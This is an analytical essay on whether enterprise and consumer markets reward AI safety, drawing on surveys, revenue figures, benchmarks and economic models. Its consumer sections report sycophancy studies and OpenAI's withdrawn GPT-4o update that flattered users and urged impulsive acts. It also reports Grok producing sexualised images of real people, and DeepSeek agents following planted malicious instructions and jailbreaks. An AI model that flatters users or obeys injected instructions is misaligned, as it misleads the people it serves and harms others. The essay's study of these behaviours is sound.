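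Even when a model is better calibrated, a buyer can't always tell from its confidence which answers to check. A model that claims 90% confidence on every task and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues measured separately whether models were more confident when they were right. Newer models generally did better on this measure on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse than older ones.

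Benchmarks now also measure how well models resist malicious users. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how models respond to hazardous requests. Several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use. Every model's safety score fell when testers added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A bank with a public chatbot needs to know its model's score under jailbreaks, but Stanford HAI found that developers vary widely in whether and how they report it.

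## What do enterprise buyers reward when they choose a model?

A company can learn little from benchmarks about how a model will behave in its own offices, so buyers have to decide for themselves which qualities matter. Surveys record their stated priorities, and sales figures give some idea of what they pay for.

### What buyers tell surveys

For *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. When it asked why companies switched language models, 46% named security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities. Respondents could evidently give more than one reason. With 600 answers, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the four reasons were practically tied.

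The question also grouped security with safety. A company worried that its files might leak would have given the same answer as one worried that the model might help criminals, though only the leak would do the company itself much harm.

A year later another venture-capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, surveyed 100 chief information officers (CIOs, the executives in charge of a company's technology). *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability when companies chose a model. One explanation is that several models had become accurate enough for ordinary work, so companies could compare them on other things.

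In October 2026 Gartner, a research firm that advises IT departments, reported that CIOs and other IT leaders saw AI risk growing faster than AI value in their organisations. Gibson (2026) repeats the finding in *AI risk is growing faster than AI value* and gives results from a Gartner survey of more than 2,000 CIOs and technology executives.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answer |
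|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2024 | 600 IT decision-makers in the US | Reasons for switching models | Security and safety 46%, price 44%, performance 42%, new capabilities 41% |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2025 | 100 CIOs | How companies choose and buy models | Security and cost matter more than before |
| Gartner, second quarter of 2026 | Over 2,000 CIOs and technology executives | Plans for AI agents, and readiness to govern them | 71% expect to deploy agents within a year, 21% can govern them |

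All three firms have a financial interest in the answers. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, while Gartner sells advice about the risks it reports. They also asked different people different questions, so the table can't show whether buyers care more about safety than they used to. Only Menlo asked directly why companies had changed models, and its respondents may have preferred to give a reason that sounded responsible.

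### Worried companies keep buying

A CIO can believe that risk is growing faster than value and still be right to buy more AI. Suppose a company's AI systems bring in $10 million a year and cause expected losses of $1 million. The next year, those figures rise to $12 million and $1.5 million. Risk has grown by 50% and value by 20%, but the company's net gain has risen from $9 million to $10.5 million.

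Companies also see using too little AI as a risk. In Gartner's (2026) survey of emerging risks for the third quarter of 2026, choosing the wrong AI strategy and losing out to competitors who use AI better both entered the top five. A manager who fears being overtaken has a reason to deploy agents before anyone has worked out how to supervise them. That may help explain why so many of the companies in Gibson's figures plan to use agents they aren't ready to govern.

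Companies that try to reduce the risk often change their own practices rather than their choice of model. Martins (2026), in *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI*, reports that the analyst Daryl Plummer recommended stricter rules on data use and limits on who can use a model. Both measures can prevent harm, but they don't increase revenue for labs with safer models. They may even reduce demand for such models, since a company that gives agents no access to its payment system has less reason to pay for an agent it could trust there.

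Small trials can hide the need for such limits. Rita Sallam, another Gartner analyst, argues in the firm's *Scaling AI Means Closing the Risk Gap* (2026) that testing AI in a few controlled settings creates an illusion of safety. A trial with 200 tasks will usually miss a fault that appears once in 2,000, but a company that then runs 20,000 tasks a day will encounter it about ten times daily.

### Most of the money goes to new models

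According to Anthropic's prospectus, models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That comes to at least $13.5 billion out of roughly $17 billion. Customers evidently switch to new models quickly, and the obvious reason is that new models can do more.

Buyers may also switch to new models for other reasons. A lab can make its newest model the default or retire an old one, and subscribers may then switch without choosing to. New models may also make fewer mistakes or cost less for the same work. But if buyers highly valued a long record of safe use, more of them would probably stay with an older model until its successor had built its own.

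Replacing models quickly also limits how much buyers can learn about them. A firm that gives a model 100 tasks every working day needs about 14 months to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and by then buyers have moved most of their spending to other models.

Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, companies usually upgraded their models without changing providers. Menlo Ventures surveyed about 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* and found that 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider in the past year, while 11% had changed providers. The remaining 23% had done neither.

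Habit and the effort of switching explain part of this loyalty. *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, an analyst note from the investment-data firm PitchBook, puts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at 54% of enterprise coding. According to PitchBook, the tool is built so deeply into customers' testing and compliance systems that they would not leave it for a better model. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, while switching remains difficult. PitchBook writes for investors, who welcome claims that customers can't easily leave. If PitchBook is right, though, a high market share partly reflects past choices, and a lab's model could get worse in some ways for a while before the lab lost share.

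In Computer Weekly's *Gartner warns AI model advantage is shrinking* (2026), Gartner analysts argue that the abilities of the leading models are converging. They advise companies to stop chasing the latest model and work instead on their data, their processes and their staff's understanding of AI. If two models do a job equally well, their developers have to compete on something else, which could be safety but could also be price.

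### Does a reputation for safety bring in customers?

Anthropic is the natural test of whether enterprise buyers reward safety, because it has promoted itself as the safety-minded lab since its founding. It tells investors in its prospectus that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises and that a safety lapse could cost it revenue. This is only the company's opinion of its own appeal, but it gives Anthropic's managers a financial reason to avoid a visible lapse.

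Market shares seem at first to support the claim. Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic's share of company spending on access to language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, but Anthropic's later accounts confirm that its business grew enormously.

But Anthropic also had some of the best programming models in those years, and companies spent the most on programming. The figures therefore don't show whether a customer chose Claude because it wrote better code or because Anthropic seemed careful.

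Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 helps a little to distinguish demand for safety from demand for capability, because the company was still presenting itself as the safety-focused lab when its models fell behind. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked three successive versions of its Opus model and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If customers had mainly been buying safety, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. The comparison is rough because Anthropic also cut its prices, and news that summer could have damaged its reputation for safety.

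### Sales after the summer incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI labs' models reached real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% that quarter (about 45% on the early figures), so customers clearly did not leave in large numbers. But the increase doesn't show that they didn't care about models behaving dangerously.

Much of the growth had already happened by July, when Sacra puts Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $65 billion. If sales had stayed at that level for the whole quarter, Anthropic would have taken in about $16.25 billion, 41% more than the $11.56 billion it took in during the second quarter. The third-quarter total is therefore a poor guide to what customers did in August and September.

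Sacra's annualised figures follow the changes more closely, and they show a marked slowdown. The figure rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July, or roughly a third every month, and then to $80 billion by the end of October, or about 7% a month. Someone could cite this slowdown as evidence that customers reacted to the incidents just as easily as someone else could cite the 47% as evidence that they didn't.

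Neither would be right to, because too much else changed at the same time. Besides the weaker models, the price cuts and a possible summer dip, there were data retention problems with Anthropic's model Fable, which Mowshowitz lists among the causes. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss.

Suppose the incidents had cost Anthropic 5% of its sales. Without them, its quarterly growth would have been 54% instead of 47%. Growth had been 144% a quarter earlier, so nobody could have forecast the next figure closely enough to notice the missing seven points. But the lost sales would have been worth almost $900 million, enough to pay for a great deal of safety work.

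Even customers who cared might have stayed. They can react only to what they have heard, and an incident in a test may not become public for months. A company with an annual contract may have to wait for it to run out. Customers who thought a rival's models would behave in much the same way would have seen no better alternative.

A proper test would need data on weekly spending by individual customers. It would compare customers who used the models involved with similar customers who didn't, before and after each incident became known. If spending in both groups had been growing at the same rate beforehand, a gap that opened afterwards would be fairly good evidence that customers reacted to the incident. The labs have this data and could do the analysis, but they have little reason to publish it.

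### Cheap models from China

The clearest evidence about price comes from American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China investigated this use for seven months, and their Republican chairmen published the results in November. The chairmen attribute the models' success to low cost, freedom to customise and near-frontier performance. They also concede that no American open-weight model offers what the market wants at the same price.

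Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One version helps to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls, according to figures Airbnb gave congressional committees, reported in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb had reportedly said it was using Qwen instead of American alternatives because it was cheaper and faster, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.

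DoorDash, the food-delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Because $5,000 is a low threshold, the count is better evidence that its engineers readily try these models than that they depend on them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which was built into a larger system, could take six months.

Choosing the cheapest model doesn't mean that a company is indifferent to reliability. Let *c* be the price of a task, *p* the chance of an error and L what an error costs the buyer. The full cost of a task is then

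c + p · L

Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1 cents per summary and gets 2% of them wrong, while a better one costs 2 cents and gets 1% wrong. For 250,000 summaries a day, the cheap model saves $4,750 and makes 2,500 more mistakes, so it is the better choice if each mistake costs the company less than $1.90. A mistake probably costs less than that when a support agent will read and correct the summary. In code that runs a payment system, a mistake could easily cost $1,000, and the better model would be worth buying even at many times its price.

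This explains why companies can spend heavily on the most expensive models while also using free ones. It also shows where buyers don't reward reliability. If a bad summary costs the company $1 and a guest another $3, because someone wrongly refuses a refund, the better model is worth having, counting both losses. But the company will still choose the cheap one unless the guest notices and takes future bookings elsewhere.

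### What government tests found

Companies had reason to doubt the security of some Chinese models before the chairmen wrote their report. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* reports that agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that the testers had planted in their work. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

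The two weaknesses affect buyers differently. If a guest could hide an instruction in a message that made Airbnb's assistant reveal someone else's booking, Airbnb would have an expensive problem. Jailbreaks mostly threaten people other than the buyer. A criminal who wants malware can download the model and run it at home, so Airbnb wouldn't protect anyone by choosing a different model for its summaries.

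These tests do not show that Airbnb or DoorDash chose badly. They covered earlier models from one developer, while Airbnb uses its own versions of another developer's models. A company can also limit what a model can do, so that a hijacked assistant has nothing valuable to reveal. The NIST centre is part of a government that wants American models to win, but it published measurements that others can try to repeat.

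Newer Chinese models are more worrying because they are more capable. NIST described a model from the company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyberattacks, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, and anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing power. The chairmen add that several South Korean banks and other financial institutions were hacked in autumn 2026, reportedly by an attacker using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American company that uses DeepSeek to sort support tickets bears none of the losses from such an attack.

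It also has almost no influence over the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so the developers would lose no revenue if the two companies stopped using their models. The case for leaving safety to the market assumes that customers can withhold money, which these two cannot do. The trend is also hard to measure, because a survey of spending will miss most of the use.

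Companies did address one kind of safety. They greatly reduced the risk that customer data would reach China by running the models on American servers, as the committees acknowledge. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation* (2026) quotes a letter to DoorDash in which the chairmen also accept that such models offer an alternative to depending on a few suppliers. For a company, keeping its data and being able to change supplier are also forms of security.

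### Customers with demands of their own

MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers spending $1 million a year when its annualised revenue was $47 billion. One such customer accounted for about 0.002% of that revenue and so had little power alone, but customers have more influence when many of them need the same thing.

Financial regulators push banks to scrutinize their technology suppliers. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank that relies on a technology supplier for an important function must have a contract that lets it inspect and audit the supplier. American regulators likewise expect banks to investigate suppliers before signing and to monitor them afterwards. A lab that refuses such terms can't easily sell to banks, so even a lab that cares only about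 profit has a reason to accept them.

Labs have changed their practices in ways that suit these customers. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training its models by default on data that businesses sent through its API. In January 2025 Anthropic obtained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Both changes address questions that a security department would ask before approving a purchase, though it is hard to prove that demand caused either one.

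These reviews mostly concern how the supplier handles data, who has access to it and what happens when something breaks. An auditor can check all of this from records and contracts. A bank can't learn from a certificate for good management how often the model gives wrong advice, let alone whether it would pursue goals of its own. Some of the pressure to hold these reviews also comes from the law rather than from market demand, and a company outside a regulated industry may not hold one.

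The Pentagon, by contrast, used its power as a customer to seek fewer restrictions. It wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An ordinary customer would have bought from another company. After President Trump's order to federal agencies, the Pentagon went further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can also discourage other companies from using Anthropic's products in military work.

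Nolan writes that the courts have split over this. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost, awarded in 2025, was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The designation puts much more revenue at risk, because any company that sells to the military might decide to avoid Claude. Overall revenue shows no sign of this so far, since it more than doubled in the quarter after the order. But as with the summer incidents, growth that fast could hide a considerable loss.

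Both of the disputed restrictions protect people who don't pay for the model, such as citizens whom the government might watch. The supplier asked the Pentagon to give up something it wanted for the benefit of others, and the Pentagon punished it for asking. Few customers could designate a supplier a risk, as the Pentagon did, but any customer may resent a restriction that protects only outsiders. For example, a fraud investigator whose model refuses to collect personal details will try another lab.

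### Which qualities earn a lab money?

Economists often work out what buyers pay for a single quality by comparing the prices of many products. With houses, they can estimate what people pay for a garden by comparing homes that are otherwise alike. The same method for AI models would use an equation such as

ln(price) = a + b₁ · capability + b₂ · speed + b₃ · safety

where b₃ shows how much more buyers pay for a safer model of equal capability and speed. The difficulty is that a new model usually changes all three at once. There are few pairs of models that differ only in safety, and a lab's prices also depend on its costs and its rivals. Until somebody finds a way around this, one has to judge from cruder evidence.

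| Quality | What buyers have done | Does purchasing reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to do the buyer's own work | Moved most spending at Anthropic to models less than six months old | Yes, strongly |
| Low price | Used free Chinese models for routine tasks | Yes, where mistakes are cheap |
| Control of the buyer's data | Hosted models themselves and demanded audit rights | Yes, partly because of regulation |
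| Consistency on ordinary tasks | Left few figures that separate it from capability | Probably, where the buyer notices failures |
| Resistance to criminal misuse | Adopted open models whose safeguards are easy to remove | No visible reward |
| Restrictions that protect outsiders | Punished Anthropic for them, in the Pentagon's case | Sometimes the reverse |
| Absence of hidden goals | No reaction that the sales figures can show | Unknown |

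Consistency is the most uncertain of these. Programmers notice when a model breaks their code, and Anthropic seems to have lost business within months because of the disappointing Opus models. But people who disliked those models may have found them less able, less consistent or less pleasant to work with, and revenue figures don't show which. A lab deciding where to spend its next $10 million has better information, because it can see which customers left and read what they wrote to its support staff. It will learn much less from customers about a model that helps a criminal or hides its goals, because customers may not notice these problems or be the ones harmed.

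## Do consumers prefer safer models?

Customers sometimes like a model because of a trait that does harm. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot whether she was in the right. If the chatbot invents a legal case to support her, the problem is missing information, and she will want a different chatbot once somebody shows her that the case doesn't exist. But if it just tells her that she did nothing wrong, she can still like the answer even after a friend warns her that the chatbot agrees with everybody. She may then fall out with her sister for good, which also harms the sister, who never used the chatbot.

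R′, the revenue from one more unit of safety work, is too small when buyers can't see quality. It is negative when buyers dislike the safer behaviour, so the lab would lose money by making the model more honest even if the work cost nothing. An audit might not help, since some buyers might use it to find the most flattering model.

### What flattery does to people

Researchers call this excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is in 11 AI models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

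Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested the effects of sycophancy. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a critical model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas.

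Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. Participants said they would return to the flattering model, but nobody checked whether they did. Many also described it as objective, fair or honest, so part of its appeal may come from a mistake that a warning could correct. Telling some participants that the reply came from an AI didn't reduce its influence, but no one was told that the AI was flattering them. The alternative was a model that disapproved, so participants may have disliked the criticism more than they liked the flattery.

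### What later experiments found

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people chat briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, without labels, and choose which one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45%, a large group of potential customers, preferred a model that didn't flatter them.

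Comparison with the neutral model also casts some doubt on the harm from sycophancy. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic model didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral model did. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but the result suggests that criticism in one group explains part of the difference they found.

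In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether more flattery wins more approval. They instructed three versions of one OpenAI model to behave in ways ranging from "objective" to extremely sycophantic, and left a fourth with its ordinary behaviour. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales. The table compares these ratings with the model's accuracy in a separate test, in which a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

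| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respectfulness, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Extremely sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Demand may not push labs towards ever more flattery, because a lab that moved from the ordinary version to the extreme one would lose 51 points of accuracy and gain no measurable approval. But moving from the ordinary version to the objective one would add 22 points of accuracy and lose 0.64 points of satisfaction, so demand may keep models about as sycophantic as they are now. On one test, the ordinary version agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral.

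Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the objective version contradicted them. If the tone was the problem, a lab could make the model politer without making it less honest. But too much warmth may reduce trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy made users trust the model less when it was also very friendly, because they found it inauthentic or manipulative.

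### Does the appeal last?

Most of these ratings and choices came minutes after a conversation, but a person's opinion of a model may change over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,996 people rated models repeatedly over about a month. At first, they found models that sought a personal relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than models that avoided one, but this appeal declined with use. The paper concludes that short-term preferences, like those labs use in training, overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

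The appeal of sycophancy seems to wear off less. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with an assigned model in 12 sessions. People with the sycophantic model felt better understood from the start, and the feeling grew. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The trial paid people to keep talking to their assigned model, so it measured whether their approval lasted, but not whether they would have kept using the model by choice.

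### How user approval changed GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update gave user approval more weight, and the resulting model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on several signals, such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

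Before the release, a small number of users who tried OpenAI's new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. By Sunday, April 27, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

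Market feedback helped cause this failure and helped end it. OpenAI saw in a small trial that people liked the answers, and within days a much larger public noticed the pattern. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, which would be unnecessary if user approval were a reliable guide.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, despite more protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Free users couldn't choose it, so the share among paying users was higher. If one user in 20 paid, for example, the share would have been 2%.

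The protesters weren't asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn, and many valued GPT-4o for its warmth or its help with creative writing. Even so, a small group of paying customers kept the model available for six months after OpenAI tried to retire it.

### Downloads during the Pentagon dispute

Consumers have also rewarded a lab for refusing to give up limits on military use of its models. In late February 2026, Anthropic kept its limits, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to figures from the market-research firm Sensor Tower, reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday, February 28, as on the day before. Claude became the top app in Apple's American store, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by 60% in two days.

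These changes were large for Anthropic but small for OpenAI. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so 1% of ChatGPT's users moving to Claude would have increased Claude's audience by 60%. The number of Americans using ChatGPT each day fell by 13% that Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but much of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull, since Sunday's number was only 2% lower than the previous Sunday's.

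People's motives varied too. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that some people who left ChatGPT mentioned a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting President Trump. The QuitGPT boycott campaign had started in January, before the Pentagon agreement. The campaign claimed 2.5 million signatures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how many people cancelled subscriptions.

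Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs from an app-data company, tracks what happened next. The table gives each app's share of the Americans who use a leading chatbot app on an average day.

| Month in 2026 | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| February | About 4% | 15.3% |
| March | 10% | 13.5% |
| May | About 17% | 10.6% (in a count with one more app) |

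Claude's share grew about 2.7-fold in February and 2.5-fold in March. Nearly all of February's growth came before that last weekend. Apptopia attributes the rise largely to a better product and advertising for the app. The dispute may still have mattered, because that growth rate usually gets harder to sustain as an app gets bigger.

Most of the gain lasted at least six months. According to Apptopia, Claude still had 14.4% of daily users in August, though its downloads were 57% below their March peak. But most Claude users also used ChatGPT. Apptopia found that their share was 65.8% in May, up from 58.3% in January, and that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days.

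This is evidence of lasting choices, which the sycophancy experiments can't provide. But it is only weak evidence of demand for safer models, because customers who switched were rewarding a company's conduct, and Claude was no safer on March 1 than a week earlier.

### Grok's users after the image scandal

A harmful feature attracted many people to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Users of his social network X then asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. It conservatively estimates that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

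During the scandal, X's head of product announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history, without mentioning the images. The separate Grok app's share of daily users also rose, from 12% in December to a record 15.2% in January. Its worldwide downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures relayed by Social Media Today.

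Some people may have left in disgust when they heard what had happened. Others may have lost interest because X had restricted the feature in January, or because rivals had improved. Download figures can't separate these motives, but they do show that publicity about a serious harm didn't cause an immediate exodus. Better information wouldn't have stopped the people making the images, since they knew what Grok was doing and the victims were other people.

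### Does it matter who pays?

A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount whether she sends ten messages or a thousand. The lab mainly needs her to renew. If a share *r* of subscribers renew each month, each one pays on average

20/(1 − r)

before leaving. That comes to $200 when *r* is 90% and $222 when it is 91%. If flattery raises renewals by that single point, it earns the lab $22 per subscriber. If people come to regret the advice and cancel, the lab loses money by the same arithmetic.

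Advertising also lets a lab earn more from longer conversations, even with people who would never subscribe. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. A lab has to weigh that income against annoying its users. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* that a lab should show an advertisement only when the immediate payment exceeds the long-term value of an answer without one. That value includes the chance that the user later subscribes.

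Advertising can also improve quality. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that a more capable model predicts more accurately what a user wants, which makes its advertisements more valuable. Advertising can therefore pay for a useful service for people who would otherwise get none. Neither economic model covers flattery, so the claim that advertising makes it worse remains a guess.

Most people who use ChatGPT are on free plans, and free users can influence a model by rating its answers. But a thumbs-up reflects how an answer feels, and users often give it before they have acted on the answer. Charging them might make a lab depend more on whether they stay, but it doesn't guarantee that they will pay for reliability or safety. On January 8, X limited Grok's image-making to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly, but X did not bar requests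 to put real people in revealing clothing until the following week, so in the meantime it was charging for the feature that had caused the harm.

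## Does competition between labs raise or lower safety?

A lab has to sell much the same model to customers who want different things, and it has the strongest reason to please those it might lose. Michael Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) showed that favoring those customers can make quality too low or too high, even if every buyer can judge it perfectly and no one else is harmed.

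### Quality for the customer who might leave

Suppose a lab charges 100 customers $20 a month each. Half are students who would pay no more than that, and half are accountants who would pay up to $30. A safety improvement is worth $1 a month to each student and $6 to each accountant, or $350 a month in total. If the lab raises its price by more than $1, the students leave, and it loses more from them than it could gain from the accountants. The lab can earn only $100 a month from the improvement, so it won't make the improvement if doing so costs $200 a month.

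Now suppose the improvement is worth $6 to each student and $1 to each accountant. The total value is still $350, but the lab can raise its price to $26 and earn an extra $600. It would therefore be willing to spend $500 on the improvement, which is more than the $350 it is worth to customers.

For a given number of customers, R′ (the revenue from one more unit of safety) depends on how much the marginal customer, the one closest to leaving, values that unit, while B′ (the benefit to all buyers) depends on how much the average customer values it. The lab supplies too little safety when the average customer values it more than the marginal one does.

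Spence studied a seller without rivals. When labs compete, the marginal customer is often someone about to switch to another lab, such as a programmer who can change models in a minute, while a hospital that has spent a year connecting a model to its records is unlikely to leave over one disappointing release. If the programmer cares mostly about speed and the hospital about rare errors, competition will push the lab towards speed. The lab can charge the hospital more for a special version, but the versions often share most of their training, so the lab can't easily make the hospital's model better aligned than everyone else's.

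### Safety work by downstream firms

Competition among a lab's customers matters too. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one lab that sells access to several competing downstream firms. His example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot, which might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in this order:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to give its model.
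2. Each firm bargains with the lab over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete for customers.

The firms bear all the losses from accidents, such as fines and damaged reputations, so the lab's only reason to prevent accidents is that firms will pay more for a safer model.

Let *x* be the amount of useful safety data behind a firm's chatbot, including whatever the lab has supplied. Accidents add b/x^β to the cost of serving a customer, where *b* measures how expensive they are and β how quickly more data prevents them. Let A measure how much a firm's profit falls when its costs rise, and λ the price of one more unit of data (it has nothing to do with the earlier uses of λ). The firm chooses *x* to minimise

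bA/x^β + λx

It stops adding data when one more unit saves exactly what it costs, at βbA/x^(β+1) = λ. Solving for *x* gives

x = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The firm invests this amount minus what the lab has already supplied, or nothing if the lab has supplied more. When β is 1, the cost of accidents must quadruple for the firm to double its safety data.

Rivalry affects the result through A. A travel agency that cuts its accident costs can take customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains much less. Tsoy's formulas imply that A exceeds the value that would maximise the industry's total profit by a factor of

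(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

where *m* is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. If the products have nothing in common, γ is zero and the factor is 1, so there is no extra incentive. With ten firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is 4.

The table shows what this means for safety data when β is 1 and γ is 0.5, with invented values for the rest.

| Competing firms | Safety data each firm chooses | Best for the industry's profit | Best for profit and customers' gains as buyers |
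|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 57 | 75 |
| 10 | 44 | 22 | 42 |

Ten competing firms each use twice as much safety data as they would if they agreed on the amount that maximised their joint profit. But each uses a third less than it would if there were only two firms, because it has fewer customers to spread the cost over. Competition therefore raises safety compared with such an agreement, but adding more firms can lower it.

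The last column adds what customers gain from buying the product, but leaves out the direct harm accidents do to them. Counting that harm would raise the figures, so the table doesn't show that ten firms would invest too much.

### Why the lab may still hold back

Suppose a round of safety training would cost a lab $3 million and save each of ten firms $500,000. The total saving is $5 million, so the training is worth doing. But if the lab can recover only half of each firm's saving through higher fees, it would earn $2.5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it skips the training.

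The firms would be better off if each paid the lab $300,000 to do the work. In Tsoy's model this doesn't happen, because each firm bargains separately and only after the lab has decided how much to invest. By then the lab can't recover its costs by threatening not to do the work, and each firm negotiates only its own fee. The firms could sign a joint contract before training starts, but each would rather let the others pay.

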